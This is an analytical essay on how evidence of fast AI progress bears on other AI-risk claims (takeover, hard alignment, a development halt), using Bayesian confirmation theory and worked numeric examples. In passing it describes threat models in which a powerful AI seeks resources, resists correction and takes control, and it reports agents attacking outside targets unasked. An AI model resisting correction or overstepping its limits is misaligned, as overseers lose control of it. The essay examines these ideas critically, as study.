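# When one prediction of an AI worldview comes true: what follows for its other claims

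## The claims that make up the AI risk worldview

For more than twenty years a small group of researchers and writers has warned that artificial intelligence would become very powerful, that this would happen sooner than most experts thought, and that people might then lose control of it. Much of the early argument came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. More came from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, overlapping groups interested in careful reasoning and in doing as much good as possible. Most academic computer scientists dismissed the idea as science fiction.

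By late 2026, the warnings that AI would advance fast looked much more accurate than the dismissals. Many observers who had wrongly doubted those warnings now want to know what else to believe. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that the sceptics of twenty years ago said they would panic once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved famous problems in mathematics. Both have now happened, and Aaronson advises taking the old view and updating it on the fact that "the wild prophecies have come true".

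Someone who follows that advice still has to decide whether AI is likely to take power from humans, whether making it safe is as hard as the people at MIRI think, and whether to support a halt to its development. A forecaster could have been right about the speed of AI progress and wrong about all three questions.

### Four separate claims

A bundle, as the word is used here, is a set of claims that people usually hold and argue for together, though each could be true without the others. The headline prediction is the claim by which the public knows the bundle. The AI bundle has four main parts:

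1. AI capabilities would grow fast, so that within years or a couple of decades AI systems would do a wide range of skilled mental work. This is the headline prediction.
2. There is a substantial chance of takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes.
3. Alignment is hard. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers or users intend.
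4. Governments and companies should adopt certain policies against the danger, up to and including a worldwide halt.

Some of these claims could hold while others fail. Capabilities could grow fast while alignment turned out to be ordinary engineering. Alignment could be hard but takeover unlikely, if people kept badly aligned systems away from anything important. Takeover could also be a real danger even if a careful developer could align a system easily, since some developers are careless. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes roughly this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

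The case for a policy needs its own premises about enforcement, cost and what rivals will do. A policy can also be right for reasons that have little to do with takeover. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement that Rob Bensinger mainly wrote and Yudkowsky reviewed, calls for an international "off switch" for advanced AI development in order to prevent extinction. MIRI adds that the same mechanism would help with smaller mishaps, such as a flood of bot-driven misinformation during a public health emergency.

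In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) reduces the AI risk worldview to two claims: capabilities will accelerate in a transformative way, and this has a nontrivial chance of leading to human extinction. People who believe both gave him mostly optimistic investment advice ("buy Nvidia"), and it paid off. The profit depended only on the first claim, since an enthusiast who expected no catastrophe would have bought the same shares. The policy recommendations rest on the second claim, which Nvidia's share price does not test.

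### What has happened to the headline prediction

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures the length of software task at which the best AI systems fail half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) reports that this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Yearly growth therefore rose from a little over threefold to between eightfold and sixteenfold. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

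On the same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. He worked with Anthropic's Claude models. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Others have since verified it independently.

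AI has also begun to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of this from outside a company. Williams reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR for much of this.

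Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend lines with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in those companies' own work. For the length of task that AI completes with 80% success, estimates that extend the benchmark trend are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The estimate in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, is more than 100 times longer than either company's figure. This is a strong reason to distrust extrapolation from tidy tasks to messy ones. It is a much weaker defence of the earlier doubters, most of whom did not expect AI to manage the tidy tasks either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly every group of forecasters had predicted slower progress than occurred.

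Evidence up to 2026 strongly supports the forecast of fast growth. That forecast often comes with a more ambitious one, most of which is still about the future. Williams calls it the "superintelligence perspective". Its believers expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years. They expect the feedback loop to quickly produce systems far better than the best humans at virtually everything, and those systems to then transform the world at unprecedented speed. METR's finding at Anthropic is early evidence for the start of that sequence. Williams doubts the speed and scale of the rest, but grants that the believers have the direction right and that none of the sceptical arguments is conclusive.

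### Who accepts which

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, hold all four claims about as strongly as anyone does. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that a congressman held up the book in the chambers of Congress in January 2026.

MIRI argues that an AI that can carry out long, complicated projects has to keep steering towards some target despite obstacles. For almost any target, it would benefit from more resources and less human interference. Developers train a modern AI until its measurable behaviour looks right, rather than designing its aims, which leaves open what it will pursue once it is far more capable and has options it never had in training. MIRI concludes that the AI's aims will probably be wrong, and that developers may not get a second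 try because a powerful enough system would resist correction. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They want a worldwide halt until someone can show that superintelligence is safe to build.

MIRI's argument depends surprisingly little on the headline prediction. MIRI is fairly loose about timing. It would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if that were still two decades off. Speed matters because it leaves less time for alignment research, which MIRI thinks could take generations, but the reasons for expecting AI to have the wrong aims would be the same if progress were slow.

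Other people who take takeover seriously put its probability well below 90%. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that takeover is plausible but finds MIRI's arguments compatible with any probability from 10% to 90%. Its main counter-proposal is that developers train AI agents on research tasks short enough for people to check, then have those agents build a slightly more capable successor that still follows instructions, and so on, so that no system ever has to align one vastly smarter than itself. A commenter replied that this assumes what it needs to show, because checking whether alignment research is sound is much harder than checking whether code runs, and the chain needs a sharp overseer from the start. The disagreement is about alignment, and both sides could hold their positions however fast AI progresses.

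In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Even someone that worried must still decide which policies to support. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a limited pause by a single company against the objections of the writer Scott Alexander, who is also concerned about AI risk.

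Amodei agrees with MIRI about fast growth but disagrees about most of its supposed consequences. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned of serious dangers but also against "doomerism", which for him includes both the belief that doom is inevitable and quasi-religious thinking about risk. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and he thinks people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

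His policy has changed, however. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning strong ones. In November he still considered stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed it is possible to build AI safely, and he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His case against a halt thus depends on his view of alignment, which deserves close scrutiny because he also runs an AI company.

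In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the founding statement of the research nonprofit STABL, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan divide the claims differently. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they deny that society will change at the same pace. They think the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than any shortage of capability does.

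Kapoor and colleagues draw this as a chart with two axes, one for how seriously a person takes AI's potential and the other for how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. One corner is what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. They place many AI chief executives there and, to their surprise, some of the industry's fiercest critics. The opposite corner is for people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously. In medicine, for instance, a determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and an opponent answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether drug testing could become faster.

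In policy, they therefore treat alignment as one defence among several and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so plans that rely on aligning every model or keeping models out of the wrong hands seem fragile to them.

The AI Futures Project had already argued against an earlier version of the idea of slow social change, which Narayanan and Kapoor presented in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes two replies. The first is that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, rather than cautious hospitals, and the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The second is that the most important adopters are the AI companies themselves, which face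 few regulations or reluctant managers when they use AI to build better AI. The second reply is stronger, but it depends on whether AI can do research. Kapoor and colleagues are testing that, and in their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. The researchers also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's result at Anthropic does not contradict this, since a tool can greatly speed up researchers without being able to replace them.

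Some sceptics rejected the headline prediction too. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the whole debate to 1990s science fiction, and their *AI as Social Technology* (2026) calls it a scandal that this dream still shapes policy discussion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, is harder to classify. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that it took months of guidance from a gifted mathematician and does not mean that human-level general AI has arrived. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, also stands by his 2023 warning that generative AI might be a financial dud. The sceptics' position therefore also consists of several claims. A technology can prove theorems and still lose money, so the proof is a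 poor reason to dismiss the warning about profits.

| | Fast growth | Takeover | Alignment | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI | Yes | Expected, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Far beyond present methods | Worldwide halt |
| Amodei | Yes, and accelerating | Serious risk that good choices can make very small | Achievable with care and time | Pacing, no general pause |
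| Kapoor and colleagues | Yes, less so on open-ended work | Doubt that AI will transform society by itself | One defence among several | Resilience and institutional reform |
| Farrell and Shalizi | Reject the superintelligence forecast | Science fiction | Moot for superintelligence | No case for a halt on these grounds |

### Credence and the size of an update

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. The prior is the credence before some evidence comes in and the posterior is the credence after it. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a claim H and evidence E,

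P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. For two rival claims there is a shorter version: multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one claim is true than if its rival is.

Suppose an observer in 2015 considers only two worldviews and gives each a credence of 0.50. Fast AI growth by 2026 has a probability of 0.8 if the first is right and 0.4 if the second is right. Fast growth then happens. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1 and the observer's credence in the first worldview rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

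The observer's prior probability matters a lot. Williams defends a low prior for the superintelligence perspective, arguing that crazy things rarely happen. An observer who started at 0.05 and saw the same evidence would end just under 0.10. Evidence also favors one view over another only if the two views assign it different probabilities. If Yudkowsky's view and Amodei's both make fast growth 80% likely, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and fast growth gives the observer no reason to prefer either.

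A number like 0.8 seldom follows from a worldview alone. It usually also depends on an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption the theory needs to make a testable prediction. For example, "Aligning a superintelligence is hard" implies nothing definite about how a 2026 chatbot will behave unless someone adds that the same difficulties show up in weaker systems, and MIRI holds that many of them do not. A well-behaved chatbot might then count against the theory, or only against the added assumption.

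The last distinction is between conditional and unconditional risk. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that someone builds very capable AI. Unconditional risk is that probability multiplied by the probability that someone does build it, assuming there is no such risk otherwise. People who publish risk figures often mix the two up. Irving's 50% appears to be unconditional. MIRI's 90% depends on a different condition, the absence of an aggressive policy response, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

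An observer in 2015 might have given very capable AI a 0.3 probability of arriving within their lifetime and put the conditional risk, if it arrives, at 0.2. Their unconditional risk was then 0.06. Because of progress over the next decade, they raise the 0.3 to 0.9, and the unconditional risk rises to 0.18. They are right to be three times as worried, even though they have learned nothing about how dangerous such an AI would be.

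## How evidence for one claim bears on the others

The observer whose risk figure tripled treated the claims in the AI bundle as separable and changed only one credence in response to fast growth. But some philosophers hold that evidence never bears on a single claim, only on a set of claims together. Someone who accepts this might conclude that the whole worldview passed a test when the forecast of fast growth came true.

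### Tests of groups of hypotheses

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, first argued in 1894 that a hypothesis in physics seldom implies anything observable by itself (Brenner 1990, *Holism a century ago*). To predict what an instrument will show, a physicist also needs a theory of the instrument and assumptions about its surroundings. If the prediction fails, at least one member of the group is false, but in Duhem's words "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

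The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes Duhem's best-known example. Newton and later physicists built a theory on the idea that light is a stream of particles, and it implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault's experiment showed the opposite. Duhem thought it rash to conclude that light does not consist of particles, because the theory also contained assumptions about how water and air act on the particles. Physicists who wanted to keep the particle view could have changed those assumptions instead.

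Astronomers have had to choose which assumption to give up when a prediction failed. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, Adams and Le Verrier kept the mechanics and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Le Verrier then explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, and several astronomers reported seeing it. But Vulcan does not exist; the error was in Newton's theory, and the anomaly remained unexplained until Einstein replaced it.

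Duhem limited the point to physics. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) extended it to all beliefs about the world, which he argued face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". On this view, a person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others. The philosopher Gillies treats the two positions as separate theses. The difference matters for an AI worldview because Duhem wrote about which claims to blame when a prediction fails, while Quine also denied that a statement can gain support in isolation. Quine's version therefore also covers which claims get credit when a prediction succeeds.

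Even so, Quine's view is little help to someone who wants fast growth to vindicate the whole AI risk worldview. Quine holds that observations test "the whole of science", which includes the physics of computer chips and much else that AI sceptics also believe. Credit spread that widely would not favour the warnings about takeover. Quine also accepts that some statements are more closely tied to particular experiences than others. A strange sight on Elm Street would make people revise their beliefs about the brick houses there long before they revised logic. A strict holist therefore still needs a way to say which claims an observation affects most.

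Duhem's narrower thesis applies only to the premises needed to make a prediction. When the prediction succeeds, philosophers call those premises working posits. The claim that alignment is hard was not a working posit of the growth forecast, because an investor who bought Nvidia shares and expected no catastrophe made the same forecast without it. The claim could still gain or lose credibility when the forecast came true, but only if the two are connected in some other way.

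### An example with two claims

Let C be the claim that AI capabilities grow fast and A the claim that alignment is hard. An observer starts with a credence of 0.3 in C and 0.4 in A, and treats the claims as independent. Their credence that both are true is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

The observer now learns that C is true. Whether "C and A" is true now depends only on A, so their credence in the pair more than triples, to 0.40. Their credence in A stays at 0.40, because they have learned nothing about alignment.

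Now suppose that the observer thinks alignment is more likely to be hard if growth is fast. They give A a probability of 0.6 if C is true and 0.3 if it is false. Their initial credence in A is an average of the two, weighted by the probability of C:

P(A) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39.

When one observer learns that growth is fast (C), their probability that alignment is hard (A) rises to 0.60. Another observer might think fast growth makes hard alignment less likely, and give A a probability of 0.30 if C is true and 0.45 if it is false. Learning C lowers this observer's probability for A from 0.405 to 0.30.

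| How the observer connects C and A | A before | A after learning C | "C and A" before | "C and A" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Fast growth makes hard alignment likelier | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Fast growth makes hard alignment less likely | 0.405 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Learning that C is true multiplies the bundle's probability by the same factor in every row, 1 / 0.3 or about 3.33, because the bundle includes C and C had a probability of 0.3 in each case. So a rise in the credibility of "the AI risk worldview" doesn't show whether its claim about alignment has become more or less credible. In the bottom row, the worldview becomes more credible even though its claim about alignment becomes less so.

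### Irrelevant conjunction

Philosophers of science know the top row as the problem of irrelevant conjunction, or the tacking paradox. An irrelevant conjunct is a claim that the evidence has no bearing on, added to a claim that the evidence supports. The problem first arose for an older account of confirmation, in which evidence supports any hypothesis that logically implies it. If H implies E, then "H and X" also implies E, whatever X is, so E supports it too. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, say that X gets "a free confirmational ride".

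Bayesians say that E confirms H when E raises the probability of H, and they face a version of the same problem. Hawthorne and Fitelson call X an irrelevant conjunct if

P(E | H and X) = P(E | H),

which means that adding X to H makes no difference to how strongly H predicts the evidence. They prove that whenever E confirms H, it also confirms "H and X". Their answer to the problem is that it usually confirms the conjunction less.

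How much less depends on how one measures confirmation. With C as both the hypothesis and the evidence, and A as the added claim, the top row of the table gives these results:

- The difference measure subtracts the prior from the posterior. C gains 0.70, and "C and A" gains 0.28. The second gain is always the first multiplied by P(A | C), here 0.4 × 0.70.
- The likelihood-ratio measure divides the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For "C and A" it is about 4.9. For C alone it has no upper limit, since the observer could not have learned C if C were false.
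- The ratio measure divides the posterior by the prior. It gives 3.33 for both, so it does not penalise the added claim at all.

When C itself is the evidence, adding A to C can never make the evidence more probable, because its probability given C is already 1. Under their definition, hard alignment is therefore an irrelevant conjunct in all three rows of the table, including the one where its probability rises from 0.39 to 0.60. The definition identifies claims that did not help to predict the evidence, but the evidence can still change how probable those claims are.

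The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo thinks that a smaller boost for the conjunction does little to solve the real problem. Mayo (2013), in *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)*, illustrates the objection from Clark Glymour's 1980 book *Theory and Evidence* with a new example. Measurements of starlight bending near the sun support general relativity. By the Bayesian definition, they also support the conjunction of general relativity with the claim that water from the Fukushima nuclear plant is within safe radiation limits. Hearing that the measurements confirm this conjunction would not reassure anyone, even with the caveat that they do not confirm the part about the water.

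The example relies on a principle that many people find natural, that evidence confirming a theory also confirms whatever the theory implies. Together with the free ride, this principle would let any successful prediction confirm every unrelated claim. Hawthorne and Fitelson avoid this result by rejecting the principle. Mayo thinks the mistake is to call the conjunction confirmed in the first place. For Mayo, evidence supports a claim only if it came from a procedure that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. Mayo describes cases like the example as "bad evidence, no test", since attaching the claim about water to general relativity does not test whether the water is safe.

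A commenter on the post who signs as Corey defends the Bayesian side, arguing that the measurements make the conjunction more probable because they remove one way it could have been false. Corey compares the dispute to the difference between stocks and flows. At any moment, a person's credence in the water claim (the stock) must be at least as high as their credence in the conjunction that includes it. But the principle that Hawthorne and Fitelson reject is about changes in credence (the flow), and there is no reason why a rise in credence in the conjunction should raise credence in every part of it.

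Corey seems right about the arithmetic, and Mayo's objection doesn't change any number in the table. But Mayo is right about how people use the word "confirmed". Someone who hears that events have confirmed the AI risk worldview will usually take that to include the claim about alignment, which is the free ride that Glymour and Mayo object to. Mayo's standard also exposes a weakness in the row where A rises to 0.60. That observer raised A because they had assumed in advance that C and A were connected, not because any test had shown that alignment is hard, so the 0.60 is justified only to the extent that the assumption is.

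### Formulas for blame and credit

In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, Michael Strevens (2001) tries to work out how much of the blame for a failed prediction belongs to each hypothesis in a group. He argues that the standard Bayesian answer begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and he offers a different answer. His answer has one formula for a refuted conjunction of hypotheses and another for a confirmed one, and both have short derivations.

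Suppose an experiment shows that a hypothesis H and an auxiliary hypothesis B cannot both be true, and shows nothing else. The new credence in H is its probability given that the pair is false. H can then be true only if B is false, which had a prior probability of P(H) × (1 − P(B | H)). Dividing by the probability that the pair is false gives

new P(H) = P(H) × (1 − P(B | H)) / (1 − P(B | H) × P(H)).

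In the version with no connection, suppose the observer learns only that A and C are not both true. A falls from 0.40 to 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.88, or about 0.32, and C falls from 0.30 to about 0.20. Each claim's loss is proportional to the prior probability that it was false, so C, which was less probable, loses slightly more.

For the confirmed case, suppose that the evidence raises the probability of the pair to some new value q. With probability q, both claims are true, and so H is true. With probability 1 − q, they are not both true, and H has whatever probability it would have had after a refutation. Adding the two cases gives

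new P(H) = q + (1 − q) × P(H | H and B are not both true).

A reader could easily apply this to the AI bundle. Learning C raised the probability of "C and A" from 0.12 to 0.40, so q is 0.40. The probability of A if the pair is false is 0.32, as above. The formula then gives A a probability of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.32, or about 0.59.

The right answer is 0.40. The same calculation gives C a probability of 0.52, which is wrong because the observer has just learned that C is true.

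The formula works only when the evidence bears on A through the conjunction alone, meaning that if the conjunction is false, the evidence is equally probable whether A is true or false. Learning that C is true violates this condition. If the conjunction is false, C has a probability of 0 when A is true, because A and C can't both be true, and 0.3 when A is false.

Evidence of another kind could meet the condition. Suppose someone used C and A together to predict an event that neither claim predicts alone, and the event was about 4.9 times as probable if both were true as in each of the other possible cases. When it happened, the pair would again rise from 0.12 to 0.40, but this time A really would rise to 0.59. Because this event and the news of fast growth affect the pair equally but A differently, the rise in the pair's probability isn't enough to determine how A changed without knowing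 what the evidence was.

In 2005, Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman argued that the simplifying assumption behind Strevens's treatment is far stronger than it looks. When the evidence refutes the conjunction of H and the auxiliary, the assumption requires the failed prediction to be as probable when H is true and the auxiliary false as it is when H is false. Real experiments rarely meet this condition. Strevens replied that they had misread his central claim, which concerned only the part of the evidence's effect that comes from refuting the conjunction. Evidence can also affect H directly, and an observer has to account for that separately.

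If that is how to read the formulas, the criticism does not refute them, but they are less useful to someone deciding what to believe, who needs the total effect of the evidence. For fast growth and hard alignment, including the part that the formula leaves out lowers the figure from 0.59 to 0.40.

In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997), Mayo doubts that any calculation from prior credences can settle which hypothesis deserves the blame for a failed prediction. She says scientists often do solve this problem, by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. The same approach applies to credit for a successful prediction. Anyone who wants to know whether alignment is hard will learn more from work on alignment than from deciding how much credit each claim deserves for the growth forecast's success.

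### How a core belief survives contrary evidence

Strevens's formula for a refuted pair also helps to explain why two reasonable people can see the same result and still disagree. The psychologist Samuel Gershman built his review of the evidence on stubborn beliefs, *How to never be wrong* (2018), around the formula. He argues that people can keep a belief after a failed prediction without bias or wishful thinking, because the rules of probability sometimes imply that an auxiliary hypothesis is mostly to blame.

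A pessimist might have a credence of 0.9 that alignment is hard, and 0.5 in the auxiliary hypothesis that the difficulties already show up in today's systems. Together, the two claims imply that a certain present-day chatbot will misbehave in a particular test. If it behaves well, then by Strevens's formula the pessimist's credence that alignment is hard falls only from 0.90 to 0.82, while credence in the auxiliary falls from 0.50 to 0.09. By the same formula, a less committed observer who started at 0.4 for hard alignment and 0.5 for the auxiliary would go down to 0.25 and 0.38.

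However, a pessimist who protects their view by holding that today's systems do not show the difficulties can no longer treat misbehaviour by the next chatbot as strong support for it. An optimist who blames every failure on careless training has a similar problem, because they should then expect at least good behaviour from a carefully trained model.

Gershman acknowledges that his argument requires whatever replaces the discarded auxiliary hypothesis to make the surprising result nearly certain. He shows that this follows if people consider only a few auxiliary hypotheses probable and expect causes to work almost without exception. There is some evidence for the second assumption. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that a hidden second cause was blocking it, rather than accept that it worked by chance. The evidence that people consider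 only a few hypotheses probable is more mixed.

Because of their auxiliary beliefs, people can shift their views in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. In a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side became more confident of what it already believed. Psychologists long considered this irrational. Gershman cites later work by Jern and colleagues showing that a perfectly rational reader could react the same way if they thought researchers often distort their findings, because they would then treat an unwelcome study as evidence of distortion.

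Gershman and colleagues tested the general idea more directly with a game in which people looked for gold in two mines. Some players knew that a tycoon sometimes secretly put gold in a mine, so they could learn more about the mine from finding rocks than from finding gold. Others knew that a bandit sometimes swapped the contents for rocks. Players learned more from bad results in the tycoon version than in the bandit version, as the theory predicts. They also showed a general bias towards optimism, which might have other causes. Gershman says that motivated reasoning can also explain many of the phenomena in the review, and that whether people are rational in this way remains an open question.

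Doubts about AI progress lasted so long partly because a sceptic who thought that AI companies exaggerated their results could consistently dismiss an impressive demonstration. Those doubts have become much harder to defend now that outsiders have verified a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which leaves very little room for that explanation. People who disagree about alignment can still plausibly blame many auxiliary hypotheses when evidence goes against them, so even good evidence may take a long time to bring them to agreement.

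### What might connect fast growth and hard alignment

The row of the table that applies depends on whether fast growth makes it more or less likely that alignment is hard. At least three connections are plausible: fast growth leaves less time for alignment research, provides AI that can help with that research, and may come from a kind of system that is easier or harder to align than people expected.

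Fast growth leaves less time before someone builds very capable AI, which is why speed matters to MIRI. But if alignment needs thirty years of work, it needs thirty years whether very capable AI is ten years away or a hundred. Having less time makes it less likely that anyone solves the problem before they need the solution, which raises the risk of takeover. Fast growth therefore supports A only if "hard" means "hard to solve in time". People who argue about whether alignment is hard often do not say whether they mean this, so they can misunderstand each other.

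Capable AI can also do some of the research. In the thirty-year example with ten years left, AI would have to make alignment research three times as fast. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a speed-up in AI research is possible, but it measured progress in capabilities, and faster capabilities research brings the deadline closer. If AI makes alignment research three times as fast but cuts the time left from ten years to five, researchers finish only fifteen years' worth of the thirty needed. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. The plan to have each generation of AI agents align its successor assumes that AI can help alignment enough. If alignment research is as hard to check as the plan's critic thinks, AI will help capabilities more.

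How the growth happened may matter more than how fast it was. An observer in 2026 knows that C is true and also that the growth came from very large neural networks, which developers trained first on human writing and then by rewarding success on tasks. Knowing how the growth happened can change the observer's view of alignment even if they thought its speed had no bearing on it.

Suppose an observer in 2015 thought that fast growth, if it came, was equally likely to come from systems trained mainly on human writing or from some other kind. They gave hard alignment a probability of 0.3 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, because a system trained mainly on human writing would at least understand what people want. Their probability of hard alignment given fast growth was therefore 0.4, the same as without fast growth. They then saw fast growth come from systems trained mainly on human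 writing, so their probability of hard alignment should now be 0.3.

A follower of MIRI might swap the two numbers, on the grounds that developers do not design these systems' aims and that a system may understand what people want without caring about it. For that observer, the same facts raise A to 0.50. The two observers disagree about what the training method implies, a question that researchers can study but that the speed of progress will not settle.

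These connections point in different directions, and it is not obvious that their combined effect is large. Someone who says that fast growth supports the claim that alignment is hard should be able to say how probable they would have thought hard alignment was if growth had been slow. If they would have thought it just as probable, fast growth has given them no new reason to think alignment is hard. Ideally they would have written down their probabilities for both fast and slow growth before the growth happened, since it is very easy to find a connection afterwards.

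### From conditional to unconditional risk

Takeover differs from hard alignment in one important respect. Alignment could be hard in a world where nobody ever builds very capable AI, but takeover could not happen there. Suppose for now that takeover is possible only if C is true, and that an observer puts the conditional risk, the probability of takeover given C, at 0.10. Before they know whether C is true, their unconditional risk is

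0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03.

When they learn C, it rises to 0.10. The conditional risk is 0.10 throughout.

The arithmetic is the same as in the free ride, but here the result is what the observer wants to know. "Takeover happens" already includes "growth is fast", so evidence for fast growth removes one reason takeover might not happen. Mayo's complaint that nobody has tested the added claim still applies to the conditional probability of 0.10, but it doesn't make the increase from 0.03 to 0.10 less reasonable.

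The increase can even go together with good news about alignment. Suppose that, given fast growth, takeover has a probability of 0.22 if alignment is hard and 0.02 if it is not. With A at 0.40, this gives the conditional risk of 0.10 used above. The observer in the bottom row of the table thinks that fast growth makes hard alignment less likely, so their conditional risk is lower:

0.30 × 0.22 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.08.

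Their unconditional estimate of takeover risk rose from 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024 to 0.08 when they learned C. It more than tripled even though they now think alignment is easier. Someone who saw only the increase might wrongly conclude that pessimists about alignment had persuaded them.

Once an observer is nearly certain of C, another benchmark record cannot raise their unconditional risk much by making C more probable. Any large change after that has to come from the conditional risk. However, if an observer thinks takeover requires superintelligence and has not yet accepted that more ambitious forecast, their unconditional risk can still rise somewhat as the forecast becomes more probable.

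The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that slow growth brings no risk. Suppose slow growth would still eventually lead to very capable AI, with a 0.05 probability of takeover. The initial risk is then 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.065, and learning C raises it to 0.10, an increase of about half. If slow growth would be just as dangerous in the end, learning C does not change the total risk and only means the danger would come sooner. MIRI's argument is close to this last case because it depends little on speed. Estimates should rise most among people who once thought AI risk was negligible mainly because they did not expect very capable AI in any period they cared about.

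## Believing the rest because the source was right once

Fast growth can also make a warning about alignment more credible to someone who sees no connection between the two subjects, because the people who gave the warning also predicted the growth. Strevens illustrates this with an invented scientist, Newstein, who asserts two hypotheses for reasons nobody else knows. When one proves true, Newstein looks more reliable, so the other becomes more probable. This is a source effect, a rise in credence that comes from trusting the speaker more rather than from evidence about the claim itself.

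It is not irrational to trust Newstein's other hypotheses more because one proved true. People do the same when they go back to a doctor whose last diagnosis was right. Newstein presumably had some basis for each hypothesis, and someone whose methods led to one surprising truth is more likely to have good methods than someone we know nothing about.

### The size of the effect

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a certain source is reliable about AI. A reliable source's bold claims come true with probability 0.8, and an unreliable source's with probability 0.3. The source predicts fast growth and turns out to be right. The observer's probability for that was 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, so by Bayes' rule

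P(reliable | hit) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40.

The source also said that alignment is hard. The observer gives this a probability of 0.8 if the source is reliable and 0.2 if it is not. Before the hit, that came to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Afterwards it is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.

One correct prediction has doubled the observer's trust in the source, but the observer still considers hard alignment less likely than not. More correct predictions could never raise its probability above 0.8, because that is the probability the observer would assign if they were certain the source was reliable.

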